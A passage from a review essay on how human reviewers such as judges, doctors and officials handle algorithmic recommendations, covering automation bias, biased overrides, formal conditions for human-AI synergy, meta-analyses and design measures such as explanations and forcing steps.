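Whether people prefer a person's advice to an algorithm's depends partly on the task. Earlier studies that Logg and colleagues review found that people preferred their friends' recommendations to a computer's for books, films and jokes, and that people imagining themselves as patients more often followed a doctor's advice to have an operation than a computer's. But people gave the algorithm's advice more weight even when predicting whom a stranger would find attractive, which is a very personal task. What people say about algorithms is also a poor guide to how they use the advice. *Believing or doubting* (Barot, 2024), a review for the French data protection authority,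 describes an experiment in which the more expert doctors rated advice lower when it carried an AI label, but the quality of the advice affected their diagnoses whichever label it carried.

In the mammography and pathology experiments, experienced specialists relied less on the AI or were better at resisting its wrong suggestions. Logg and colleagues found that this kind of resistance can also make experts less accurate. They compared 70 national security professionals, most of them working for the American government, with 301 members of the public. Both groups estimated a weight from a photograph and forecast three events, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The professionals relied little on any advice, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. The size of this loss in accuracy is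 uncertain because the comparison used only three forecasts, and the advice on one of them was badly wrong.

A psychiatry experiment in Barot's review shows the same problem more directly. Clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning systems were less likely to follow a recommendation, whether or not it was right. Such reviewers will catch more of the algorithm's errors, but only because they reject more of its recommendations, including the correct ones.

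### Advice that fits a stereotype

A reviewer's overall level of trust can look sensible even when she trusts the advice about some people and doubts it about others. One example is selective adherence, which means following advice when it matches a stereotype about the person's group and setting it aside when it does not.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in the Netherlands. Their participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some participants read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. The researchers expected people to follow the algorithm more than the expert, but neither the first nor the second experiment supported that hypothesis.

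The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the human expert. Participants were apparently using the advice to support a prejudice.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, and the selective pattern did not appear. They suggest that these officials had become alert to discrimination because a national scandal had just exposed the tax authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm against parents claiming childcare benefits. This is plausible, but the experiment could not test it, and the effect may instead be weaker or less common among officials than among the public. The experiments therefore provide some evidence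 of selective adherence in general, but none that it occurs among officials.

*‘Just like I thought’* reports a related habit among Dutch police officers who took part in an experiment with a realistic mock system for predicting crime. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations made no difference. The paper describes this as somewhat hopeful, since officers who rely on their own judgment may correct faulty advice. But an officer who follows the system only when he already agrees with it will do what he would have done without it, so he won't act on its errors or learn anything from it.

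### Discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an algorithm that discriminates. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) describes the experiment, in which human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from AI systems. Some of the systems were designed to be fair and others were not.

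The professionals were just as likely to follow the unfair systems as the fair ones, so their oversight did not filter out the discrimination. Recommendations from a fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions, but the professionals' own prejudices still influenced the outcome.

Even a careful reviewer can miss discrimination by an algorithm, because it usually consists of a pattern across many cases. Suppose a program turns down a loan application from a woman with an irregular income. The refusal looks reasonable by itself, and the loan officer could discover the problem only by comparing it with the program's treatment of men whose incomes are just as irregular. If she reviews one application at a time, she doesn't see that comparison.

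In interviews and workshops, EU Policy Lab also found that professionals often put the company's interests before fairness. Some of them may have noticed that a recommendation was unfair and accepted it because it looked profitable. That would be a failure of values, or at least a disagreement about them, and getting better at spotting errors would not fix it. EU Policy Lab concludes that reviewers need clearer guidelines on when to override a recommendation.

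### What judges' overrides did

Laboratory participants have little to lose, so evidence from real courts is valuable. But it is hard to interpret, because a judge who overrides a recommendation may disagree with the score or only with the cut-off. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) separates the two. It studies bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city, where the law lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends.

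They compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 defendants out of 100 and 16 of them go on to miss court or be arrested, which is 20%. The algorithm would have released the 80 with the lowest scores. If 12 of those would have done the same, or 15%, the judge's choice of whom to release has cost five percentage points. In general, the cost of judge $j$'s discretion is

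$$\Delta M_j = M_j - M_{s(j)},$$

where $M_j$ is the misconduct rate among the defendants she released and $M_{s(j)}$ is the rate among those the algorithm would have released if it had let out the same number. A judge who is stricter than the algorithm but ranks defendants in the same order gets a difference of zero. Only disagreement about who is risky can move the figure.

The second rate can be only partly observed, because some of the defendants whom the algorithm would have released were in jail. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. The most lenient judges released nearly everyone with a low score. Angelova and colleagues extrapolated from how those defendants behaved to estimate how the ones detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

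In their 2023 working paper, they estimate that the judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of judges did no better when they overrode the algorithm than if they had chosen at random. Ninety percent did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better, and the published version repeats these two findings.

The estimates depend on the extrapolation. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98% if we assume either that all detained defendants would have behaved well or that all would have misbehaved. However, several ways of extrapolating gave similar results, as did counting only missed court dates, only new arrests or only new violent offences. Some judges may also have been pursuing aims the law doesn't allow, such as keeping parents with their children. They would then have failed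 by the legal standard without necessarily being bad at judging risk.

According to the paper, the weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warning signs that predict a lot. After hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants, but the misconduct rate did not detectably fall. In a survey, they rated demographic factors such as race as far more important than the stronger judges did, while the stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money.

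Stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and the defendants in those cases looked similar on paper. A court that monitored only override rates could not have told the two groups of judges apart.

Blame also influences which recommendations judges follow. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in Kentucky, where bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that adding a recommendation changed judges' decisions even when the prediction behind it stayed the same. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that the recommendation reduces the judge's liability for a mistake. If she releases a man who then commits a crime, she can point out that the program recommended his release.

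Elections have a similar effect in the other direction. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. The algorithm was no more accurate in election season, so the judges were responding to something other than the quality of its advice.

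The evidence on race is less settled. In a July 2023 version of her paper, Albright (2023) reported that lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. She traced this to differences between judges in how closely they followed the recommendations. The abstract of a later version omits this finding, so the finding deserves some caution.

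Such a gap can arise even if no judge treats the two groups differently. Imagine 100 white and 100 Black defendants for whom the program recommends leniency. One judge always follows it and sees 80 of the white defendants and 20 of the Black ones. Another follows it half the time and sees the rest. Then 90 white defendants receive lenient bail (80 plus half of 20) but only 60 Black defendants do (20 plus half of 80). Neither judge's record alone would show unequal treatment. The mid-Atlantic study suggests a more direct cause as well, because its weaker judges attached importance to race. It also found that the judges who were more accurate than the algorithm were fairer too.

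### Mistakes that a reviewer never sees

A judge who keeps overriding good recommendations may never notice that her results are worse than the program's. Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan, who teach management science in Berlin, built a mathematical model that shows why. *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), a summary from their business school, explains the model with the example of a doctor deciding on biopsies.

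When the machine recommends a biopsy and the doctor orders one, the lab result shows whether the machine was right, and she can adjust her trust in it. When she overrides the recommendation and orders no biopsy, she gets no result and her trust stays the same. A doctor who begins with doubts will order fewer of the recommended biopsies, so she will have fewer chances to find out that her doubts were wrong. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this biased learning. Because of it, someone can keep overriding a better machine for years without any built-in dislike of machines.

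Bail judges can see the program's mistakes when they follow its advice to release someone, but they can't see their own mistakes when they override that advice. Suppose the program recommends releasing 100 defendants, of whom 15 would be arrested again. A judge releases 80 and detains 20, and her choice is no better than random, so 15% of each group would be arrested again if released. Of the 80 she releases, 12 are arrested again, and she sees that the program was wrong about them. Of the 20 she detains, 3 would have been arrested again and 17 would not. She has jailed those 17 needlessly, but none of them can prove it, because they were never released.

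To the judge, the program appears to have failed 12 times and her overrides never. Dietvorst's experiments suggest that she will probably turn against the program, as participants did after seeing an algorithm make errors. They did so even when they had also seen their own errors, whereas this judge never sees the errors in her overrides. The opposite kind of override, releasing a defendant the program recommends detaining, would be a fairer test because the outcome would show which of them was right. But a judge who rarely does this has few chances to learn from it.

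De Véricourt and Gurkan's result is mathematical and doesn't measure how many doctors or judges are caught in this trap. The court evidence fits it in one respect, since Angelova and colleagues found that the judges who beat the algorithm and those who did worse had similar years of experience. The stronger judges were, however, much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

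## When a reviewer improves on the algorithm

The bail judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the judges who did worse, so they must have been better at choosing which cases to override. A short calculation shows how good a reviewer's choices must be to improve on the algorithm, and well over a hundred experiments show whether people's choices are usually that good.

### Appropriate reliance, augmentation and synergy

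Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. The term describes a reviewer's behaviour, not her attitude to the machine, and Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) define overreliance the same way in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. A programmer who distrusts a language model but pastes in its faulty code because she is in a hurry has still overrelied on it.

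Nobody relies on advice appropriately every time, so researchers measure how often people do. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two percentages. One is how often a reviewer switches to the advice when it is right and her first answer was wrong. The other is how often she keeps her first answer when it was right and the advice is wrong.

Augmentation means that the human and the algorithm together do better than the human alone. Synergy means that they do better together than either does alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) and many other works call this complementarity. If $H$, $A$ and $T$ are the accuracies of the human, the algorithm and the two together, augmentation requires $T > H$ and synergy requires $T > \max(H, A)$.

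Suppose a judge is right 65 times in 100, the program 75 times, and the judge using the program 70 times. That is augmentation without synergy, and the court would have made more correct decisions by following the program every time. A study showing that doctors do better with an AI product than without it is no evidence that they catch the product's mistakes, because a doctor who copied every answer from a more accurate product would also improve. As in the simulated flight task, the study has to compare the pair with the algorithm alone.

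### How good the overrides have to be

Take a decision with two options, such as release or detain. Let $a$ be the probability that the algorithm's advice is right, $f$ the probability that the reviewer overrides right advice, and $h$ the probability that she overrides wrong advice. She reaches the right decision if the advice is right and she accepts it, or if the advice is wrong and she overrides it, so the accuracy of the pair is

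$$a(1-f) + (1-a)h.$$

The algorithm alone has an accuracy of $a$. The pair does better only if the errors she corrects, $(1-a)h$, outnumber the right answers she spoils, $af$. Rearranged, the condition is

$$\frac{h}{f} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

The left side is how many times more likely she is to override a wrong recommendation than a correct one. The right side is the number of correct recommendations the algorithm makes for every wrong one. The inequality restates the earlier rule that more than half of her overrides must be correct, but it separates her skill from the algorithm's record.

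Suppose the algorithm is right in 900 cases out of 1,000 and the reviewer overrides half of its 100 errors. If she also overrides 5% of its right recommendations, she corrects 50 errors and introduces 45, so accuracy rises from 90% to 90.5%. If she overrides 10% of them, she introduces 90 errors and accuracy falls to 86%. She improves on the algorithm only if $h/f$, the share of errors she overrides divided by the share of right recommendations she overrides, exceeds 9. The ratio is 10 in the first case and 5 in the second.

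The table shows what happens when the reviewer with $h = 0.50$ and $f = 0.05$ checks algorithms of different quality.

| Algorithm alone | Ratio $h/f$ she needs to exceed | Accuracy with this reviewer (ratio 10) | Most right advice she could override and still break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 83.8% | 16.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 90.5% | 5.6% |
| 95% | 19 | 92.8% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 94.6% | 0.5% |

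With the same skill in every row, she raises the weakest algorithm's accuracy by almost nine points and lowers the strongest's by more than four. To improve on an algorithm that is right 99% of the time, she would have to override fewer than about one in 200 of its correct recommendations. That limit assumes she still catches half of the errors, which the experiments on automation bias make doubtful. Even a perfect reviewer could add only one correct decision per hundred.

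The condition also explains why advising reviewers to be humble or sceptical in general is not enough. If a humbler reviewer overrides half as often, whether the advice is right or wrong, the ratio $h/f$ stays the same. With the 90% algorithm, the reviewer who lowered accuracy to 86% would lower it only to 88%, but she would still do better by never overriding. A better reviewer, who overrides 50% of wrong advice and 2.5% of right advice, raises accuracy to 92.8%, and overriding half as often would reduce that to 91.4%. General scepticism has the opposite effects, making the first reviewer more harmful and the second more useful. A person who overrides at random has a ratio of 1, which helps only if the algorithm is wrong more often than right.

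Whether a reviewer improves on the algorithm depends on how well she can tell good overrides from bad ones. Selective humility can help. If she overrides only when she has a definite reason, as with the professor's broken leg, she may avoid many bad overrides while losing few good ones. This works only if she tends to be more confident when she is right.

### Seven clinical studies

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a closely related result. They assume that when the human and the algorithm agree, their shared answer is the final decision. If the algorithm is more accurate, synergy occurs exactly when the human's overrides are more often right than wrong. If the human is more accurate, the advice must correct more of her errors than it introduces for synergy to occur.

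They applied their theory to seven studies in which medical specialists gave a diagnosis, saw an answer from an AI (simulated in most studies), and then made a final decision. The last four columns of the table follow from their counts.

| Diagnosis | Specialists alone | AI alone | Together | Wrong advice overridden ($h$) | Right advice overridden ($f$) | $h/f$ | Ratio needed to beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
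| Knee lesions (MRI) | 76% | 80% | 77% | 66% | 20.0% | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Heart rhythm (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 29% | 17.3% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Risk of gut bleeding (video) | 73% | 83% | 78% | 49% | 16.3% | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Small-bowel lesions (video) | 78% | 81% | 80% | 39% | 9.9% | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Spinal fractures (X-ray) | 79% | 78% | 88% | 86% | 11.2% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| Ulcerative colitis (video) | 83% | 80% | 84% | 63% | 10.4% | 6.1 | 4.0 |
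| Colorectal lesions (video) | 77% | 73% | 80% | 42% | 5.5% | 7.6 | 2.7 |

All seven groups did better with the AI than without it, but only three achieved synergy. In those three, the specialists were already more accurate than the AI.

The endoscopists judging colorectal lesions overrode only 42% of the AI's wrong advice, but they accepted nearly all of its right advice and beat its accuracy by seven points. The radiologists reading knee scans ended up less accurate than the AI alone. They overrode 66% of the wrong advice and also rejected a fifth of the right advice, so a hospital that counted only the errors caught would mistake them for the better safeguard. Part of the endoscopists' gain may have come from looking at the videos again. In 245 of about 10,600 decisions, the endoscopist and the AI were both wrong at first, but the final answer was right.

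In all four studies, the specialists overrode more right recommendations than wrong ones (249 against 203 for the knee scans), so they would have been more accurate if they had intervened less. Campagner and colleagues, who report these counts, instead attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong algorithm discourages people from correcting it.

The same paper shows that appropriate reliance and synergy do not always occur together. The colitis specialists achieved synergy, although when they began with a wrong answer and the AI had the right one, they kept their own about twice as often as they switched. A reviewer can also have high rates of appropriate reliance without achieving synergy. Suppose she and an algorithm disagree in 30 cases, and the algorithm is right in 25 of them. She switches in 18 of those 25 (72%) and correctly keeps her own answer in 4 of the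 other 5 (80%). Even so, 7 of her 11 overrides are mistakes, and she ends up with 22 right answers, while the algorithm alone had 25.

### When some errors cost more than others

So far every error has counted the same. Let $B$ be the harm the reviewer prevents each time she corrects wrong advice, and $K$ the harm she causes each time she spoils right advice. She reduces the total harm if $(1-a)hB$ is greater than $afK$, or

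$$\frac{h}{f} > \frac{a}{1-a}\times\frac{K}{B}.$$

The reviewer who lowered accuracy from 90% to 86% may still be worth having if the algorithm's errors do more harm than hers. Suppose each of her errors does one unit of harm and each of the algorithm's does five. Without her, the algorithm makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, which do 500 units of harm. With her, 50 of those errors remain and do 250 units, and her 90 new errors add 90, for a total of 340. Her review therefore results in 40 more errors but about a third less harm.

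One kind of error is usually worse than the other, so the same reviewer can be useful for checking one kind of recommendation and harmful for checking the other. Suppose a screening program sorts scans into "clear" and "suspicious", and missing a cancer is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. If 99% of the "clear" results are right, a doctor who sometimes overrides them does more good than harm if her override rate for wrong results is more than 99/50, or about 2, times her rate for right ones. If 30% of the "suspicious" results are right, that ratio must be above 0.3/0.7 × 50, or about 21, because each wrong override leaves a cancer untreated. A hospital might sensibly let her add patients to the biopsy list but not remove them.

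The figure of 50 is a value judgement, so two hospitals with identical records of a doctor's overrides could disagree about whether she is a good safeguard.

### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 comparisons, or effect sizes. Each experiment reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people working with the AI. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a reviewer does.

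The experiments used different measures, so the researchers converted the results to Hedges' $g$, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the spread) of individual scores. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a $g$ of 0.5 means the averages differ by 5 points.

People with AI did better than people alone, with an average $g$ of +0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, with an average $g$ of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). On the imaginary test, the AI would raise a person's score by about 6 points, but the pair would still score about 2 points below the stronger of the two.

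The average for synergy combines two opposite results. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both ($g$ = +0.46). When the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone ($g$ = −0.54). Governments and hospitals usually adopt an algorithm because they expect it to predict better than their staff, so the negative figure is the relevant one for most reviewers.

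Two tasks from the collection show the split clearly. Cabrera, Perer and Hong asked people to spot fake hotel reviews and to identify birds in photographs. Both tasks used the same interface and participant pool, and the AI was equally accurate in each.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Because the AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks, its users needed the same ratio of about 2.7 to improve on it. Only the bird-watchers did, reaching 90%. They must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, and more if they rejected any of its right answers. The people judging hotel reviews must have rejected at least 5% of the AI's right answers.

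Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. That fits the example, since 55% accuracy at spotting fake reviews is barely better than guessing, and someone who is nearly guessing has little basis for choosing which advice to reject. But the tasks differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that people's skill made the difference. The AI's strength also matters, because a stronger AI raises the ratio that its users need. They would do worse relative to it even if they judged its advice as well as before.

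People can also misjudge how much a second opinion adds. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgment. If both opinions rest on the same shadow on a scan, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent opinions.

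Synergy also varied with the type of task. The average $g$ was −0.27 for decisions between fixed options and +0.19 for creating something, such as a text or an image, though the second figure came from only 34 effect sizes and was not significantly different from zero. The positive figure has little relevance to courts, where the reviewer chooses between fixed options.

The results varied widely, so the average can't predict what will happen with a particular program in a particular office. Many participants were online workers or students. The +0.64 for augmentation may also be too high, because the researchers found signs that experiments in which AI helped people were more likely to be published, though they found no such signs for synergy. They also point out that most experiments scored overall accuracy, which would miss the value of a person who prevents a few disastrous errors but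 makes a larger number of minor ones.

### Newer studies with generative AI

These experiments predate today's language models, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that most tested systems that sort cases into categories. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore repeated the analysis using only experiments on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. They gathered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The average $g$ is +0.53 for augmentation and −0.35 for synergy, the same pattern as before. Without outlying experiments, the synergy average is −0.20, which is still clearly negative.

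The synergy figure rests on only the 54 of 451 experiments that tested the AI by itself. The rest can show that people did better with AI, but not whether the people contributed anything the AI lacked. Another reason for caution is that AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a model from a different company check another 30. That model agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and found no incorrect numbers in the data extracted from its 30 papers. Vaccaro and colleagues call their own checks a sanity check and note that different models may make similar mistakes.

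In the new collection, people and AI did better together when they divided the work, for example by taking different parts of the task. Only three experiments in the earlier collection had assigned the parts in advance. A reviewer who makes the whole decision again after the algorithm is not dividing the work this way.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also tested bringing people in only on the questions where the AI was least confident. This avoided the usual loss of accuracy, but people added little. The AI outscored people by an average of 19 percentage points, and the best combinations beat the AI alone by about 0.3 points, or about three more right answers on a test of 952 questions.

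People can improve on algorithmic advice in some tasks. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants decided how much stock to order. A formula produced a recommendation, a language model revised it, and a person made the final choice. The average score was 0.534, compared with 0.484 for the better of the model and the person when each used the formula without the other. This gain of about 10% is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of participants, but the result covers only three versions of the task.

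Language models also make the condition $h/f > a/(1-a)$ harder to apply. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a model's output can be partly correct, or can address a question with no agreed answer. If a model's summary of a defendant's file contains nine true statements and a false one, a judge who relies on it accepts both right and wrong advice. Researchers would have to score each statement and decide how much it matters.

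### Letting people adjust a forecast

Even if reviewers make decisions less accurate, people may refuse to use an algorithm unless they can overrule it. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested both effects in one experiment. The 292 participants, most of them students in Zurich, predicted how American high school students had ranked in a national mathematics test. They saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background, and chose whether to receive a forecast from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers told them that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and selected pairs of forecasts that never differed by more than 2 percentiles.

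One group had to submit the model's forecast unchanged, while the other could change it. Participants chose the model 66% of the time when they couldn't change its forecast, and 7 percentage points more often when they could. But the forecasts they could change were less accurate, missing by an average of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for those they couldn't. Participants who could make changes were also more confident in the forecasts they submitted.

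Participants changed 63% of the forecasts, so they were not rubber-stamping them. But Sele and Chugunova found that they changed 60% of the worst quarter of forecasts, which missed by at least 26 percentiles, and 64% of the others. When participants did change one of the worst forecasts, they also moved it by less (9.6 percentiles against 11.3). They were therefore slightly less likely to change the forecasts that most needed it, whereas choosing forecasts at random would have made them equally likely to change both kinds.

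The loss of 0.6 percentiles is small, and an organization might accept it if that were the only way to get its staff to use a better model. In this experiment, though, the extra use of the model would not have made up for the loss. Suppose the model had been more accurate than the other person by 4 percentiles, roughly the model's lead over people in Dietvorst's admissions task. Choosing the model seven more times in every hundred would then have reduced the average error by 0.28 percentiles, less than half of the 0.6 that the adjustments added. The model's lead would have had to be almost 9 percentiles to offset the loss.

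The participants were not experts, and nobody told them how accurate their earlier forecasts had been. They also had no information that the model lacked. A judge who talks to the defendant has such information, so she may notice errors that nobody could find from the file alone.

### What the participants could have known

It is doubtful that the participants could have spotted the worst forecasts, since they had no extra information. The model's largest errors occur when a student does far better or worse than others with a similar profile. If nothing in the nine facts distinguishes that student, even a perfect reasoner would leave the forecast alone. In that case, the failure to correct large errors may reveal little about people's judgment.

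Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can call people's decisions biased only if a perfectly rational person could have worked out the best decision from the information in the experiment. If a forecast gives a high chance of rain, taking an umbrella is a good decision even when the day stays dry. Researchers should judge that decision by the forecast and by how much getting wet matters.

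They examined 46 studies of decisions made with AI, published between 2018 and 2021. Their standard applied to 39 of these, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to identify the best decision, and 3 of those did so for only some of the groups they compared.

One of their examples is an imaginary experiment in which people book flights with the help of an AI that predicts delays. The researchers say that the AI is right 80% of the time but not how many flights are delayed. To simplify, suppose the AI correctly classifies 80% of the delayed flights and 80% of the punctual ones. If 10 flights in 100 are delayed, it correctly warns of 8 and wrongly warns of 18, so only 31% of its warnings are right and it is sensible to ignore them. If 50 in 100 are delayed, 80% of the warnings are right and participants should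 heed them. A participant who doesn't know how many flights are delayed can't tell whether she is relying on the AI too much or too little.

Participants also need to know what each mistake costs. In another version of the example, a participant gains $0.50 for booking a punctual flight and loses $1 for booking a delayed one. If she declines to book, she loses $0.50 when the flight is punctual and gains $0.80 when it is delayed. She does best by declining whenever the risk of delay is above about 36%. Declining a flight with a 40% risk is therefore the right choice, but a study that scores her by accuracy will mark her wrong six times out of ten. Of the 39 studies, 25 scored people's answers by a different rule from the one that determined their pay.

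A well-defined problem would also help researchers find out what went wrong. According to Hullman and colleagues, a participant may start with a wrong idea of how common delays are, misread the display, combine the information badly, or choose the wrong action given what she believes. Telling her the base rate would fix the first error but not the last.

The objection weakens the claim that people in these experiments reasoned badly, but not the finding that they were less accurate than the AI. Hullman and colleagues accept that a properly randomized experiment can show that one group performed better than another. The negative average for synergy therefore still describes what happened, but it may underestimate what reviewers could achieve with better information. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyses the 106 experiments by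 whether participants learned the outcomes, and gives a similar reason to think so.

It makes no difference to a defendant whether the judge reasoned badly or lacked the facts she needed. Many real reviewers are in the same position as the people booking flights. They see a score without knowing how often such scores are right in their own county, and nobody has told them how to weigh a needless detention against a new crime. A court that doesn't give its judges this information and guidance can't count on them to correct the program, however well they reason.

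## Measures meant to make reviewers check more carefully

Designers who want reviewers to catch an algorithm's errors have usually started by giving them more information about its advice. For example, a program that recommends detention can list the facts that raised the defendant's score, so that the judge can check whether they are true. A measure like this makes the judge a better safeguard only if it raises the share of wrong advice she overrides ($h$) proportionately more than the share of right advice she overrides ($f$).

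### Explanations

People who saw an AI's explanations often became more accurate, but this doesn't show that they checked its advice more carefully. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI was much more accurate than the people in the studies they reviewed, so anything that led people to agree with it would have raised their scores. In one study, people working alone recognized fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people who saw the AI's explanations 75%.

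They therefore ran experiments in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance exam. Participants with AI help saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that supported the recommendation.

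On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer reached 88%, which is not a significant difference. The explanations made participants more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects nearly cancelled out. The logic questions showed the same pattern. On the book reviews, explanations seemed to help even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see those mistakes for themselves.

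An explanation of this sort gives evidence only for the AI's answer. If a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, an AI that wrongly calls it positive will highlight the praise, and the reader may stop before reaching the complaint. Bansal and colleagues tried to prevent this by highlighting evidence for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. Participants then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final answers were no more accurate.

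In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues attribute such disappointing results to the effort of checking. Reading an AI's explanation of its answer to a comprehension question can be as much work as reading the passage, so many people do neither and accept the answer. Explanations should help when they make checking much easier than doing the task alone. For example, finding a way through a large maze is slow, but following a route someone else has drawn is quick.

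They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, explanations reduced overreliance, and explanations that were easier to understand reduced it more. A result cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026) fits this account. In data analysis, people were better at verifying an AI's work when it was broken into steps and assumptions that they could edit.

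Anyone can check a route through a maze on the spot, but a judge can't check a forecast about a defendant that way. If a program explains a 30% score by listing his age and two missed court dates, she still can't tell whether 30% is right, because that depends on what thousands of other defendants did. But if each listed conviction linked to the court record, with the offender's date of birth beside it, she could see in seconds if one belonged to somebody else. Explanations can therefore make factual errors easy to catch while doing little to reveal a badly estimated risk.

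### Confidence displays

A confidence display shows how likely the program is to be right about each case, so that reviewers can concentrate on the doubtful ones. The AI in the beer experiment was wrong about 8 of the 50 reviews, and 7 of those 8 were among the 25 about which it was least confident. Suppose a participant accepted its answer on the other 25, getting 24 right, and decided the doubtful 25 for herself with the usual human accuracy of 82%. She would get between 20 and 21 of those right, for a total of about 89%, which is what participants with the display achieved. (They may not have worked this way, and reviews that confuse an AI may also be harder for people.)

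The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the display, because no group saw recommendations without it. The model's confidence figures were also poorly calibrated, so the researchers had to correct them first. Confidence is well calibrated if, for instance, answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Poorly calibrated figures can direct the reviewer's attention to the wrong cases. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reports that confidence displays did not lead to synergy in the 106 experiments of the earlier meta-analysis.

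### Deciding before seeing the advice

A forcing step, or cognitive forcing function, interrupts reviewers to make it harder for them to accept advice without thinking. They may have to record their own answer before seeing the advice, wait before an explanation appears, or say why the advice might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the method to medicine and aviation, where people use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", or must name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

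*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and Malaya, 2021) compared three forcing designs with two ordinary kinds of explanation in an experiment with 199 people. The forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance, but Vasconcelos and colleagues note that they also made people less likely to accept correct advice. Both $h$ and $f$ rose, so a fall in overreliance alone doesn't show that reviewers have become better at choosing which advice to reject.

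People also disliked the steps, and performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A hospital that introduced them could expect complaints, and perhaps staff who type anything into the box to get past it. The benefit was larger for people with a high need for cognition, meaning those motivated to think hard, so the people who most need a push to check seem to gain less from it.

Later evidence is less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* reports an experiment in which 373 participants made psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. These decisions resemble a bail judge's more than most laboratory tasks do, because both involve predicting what somebody will do.

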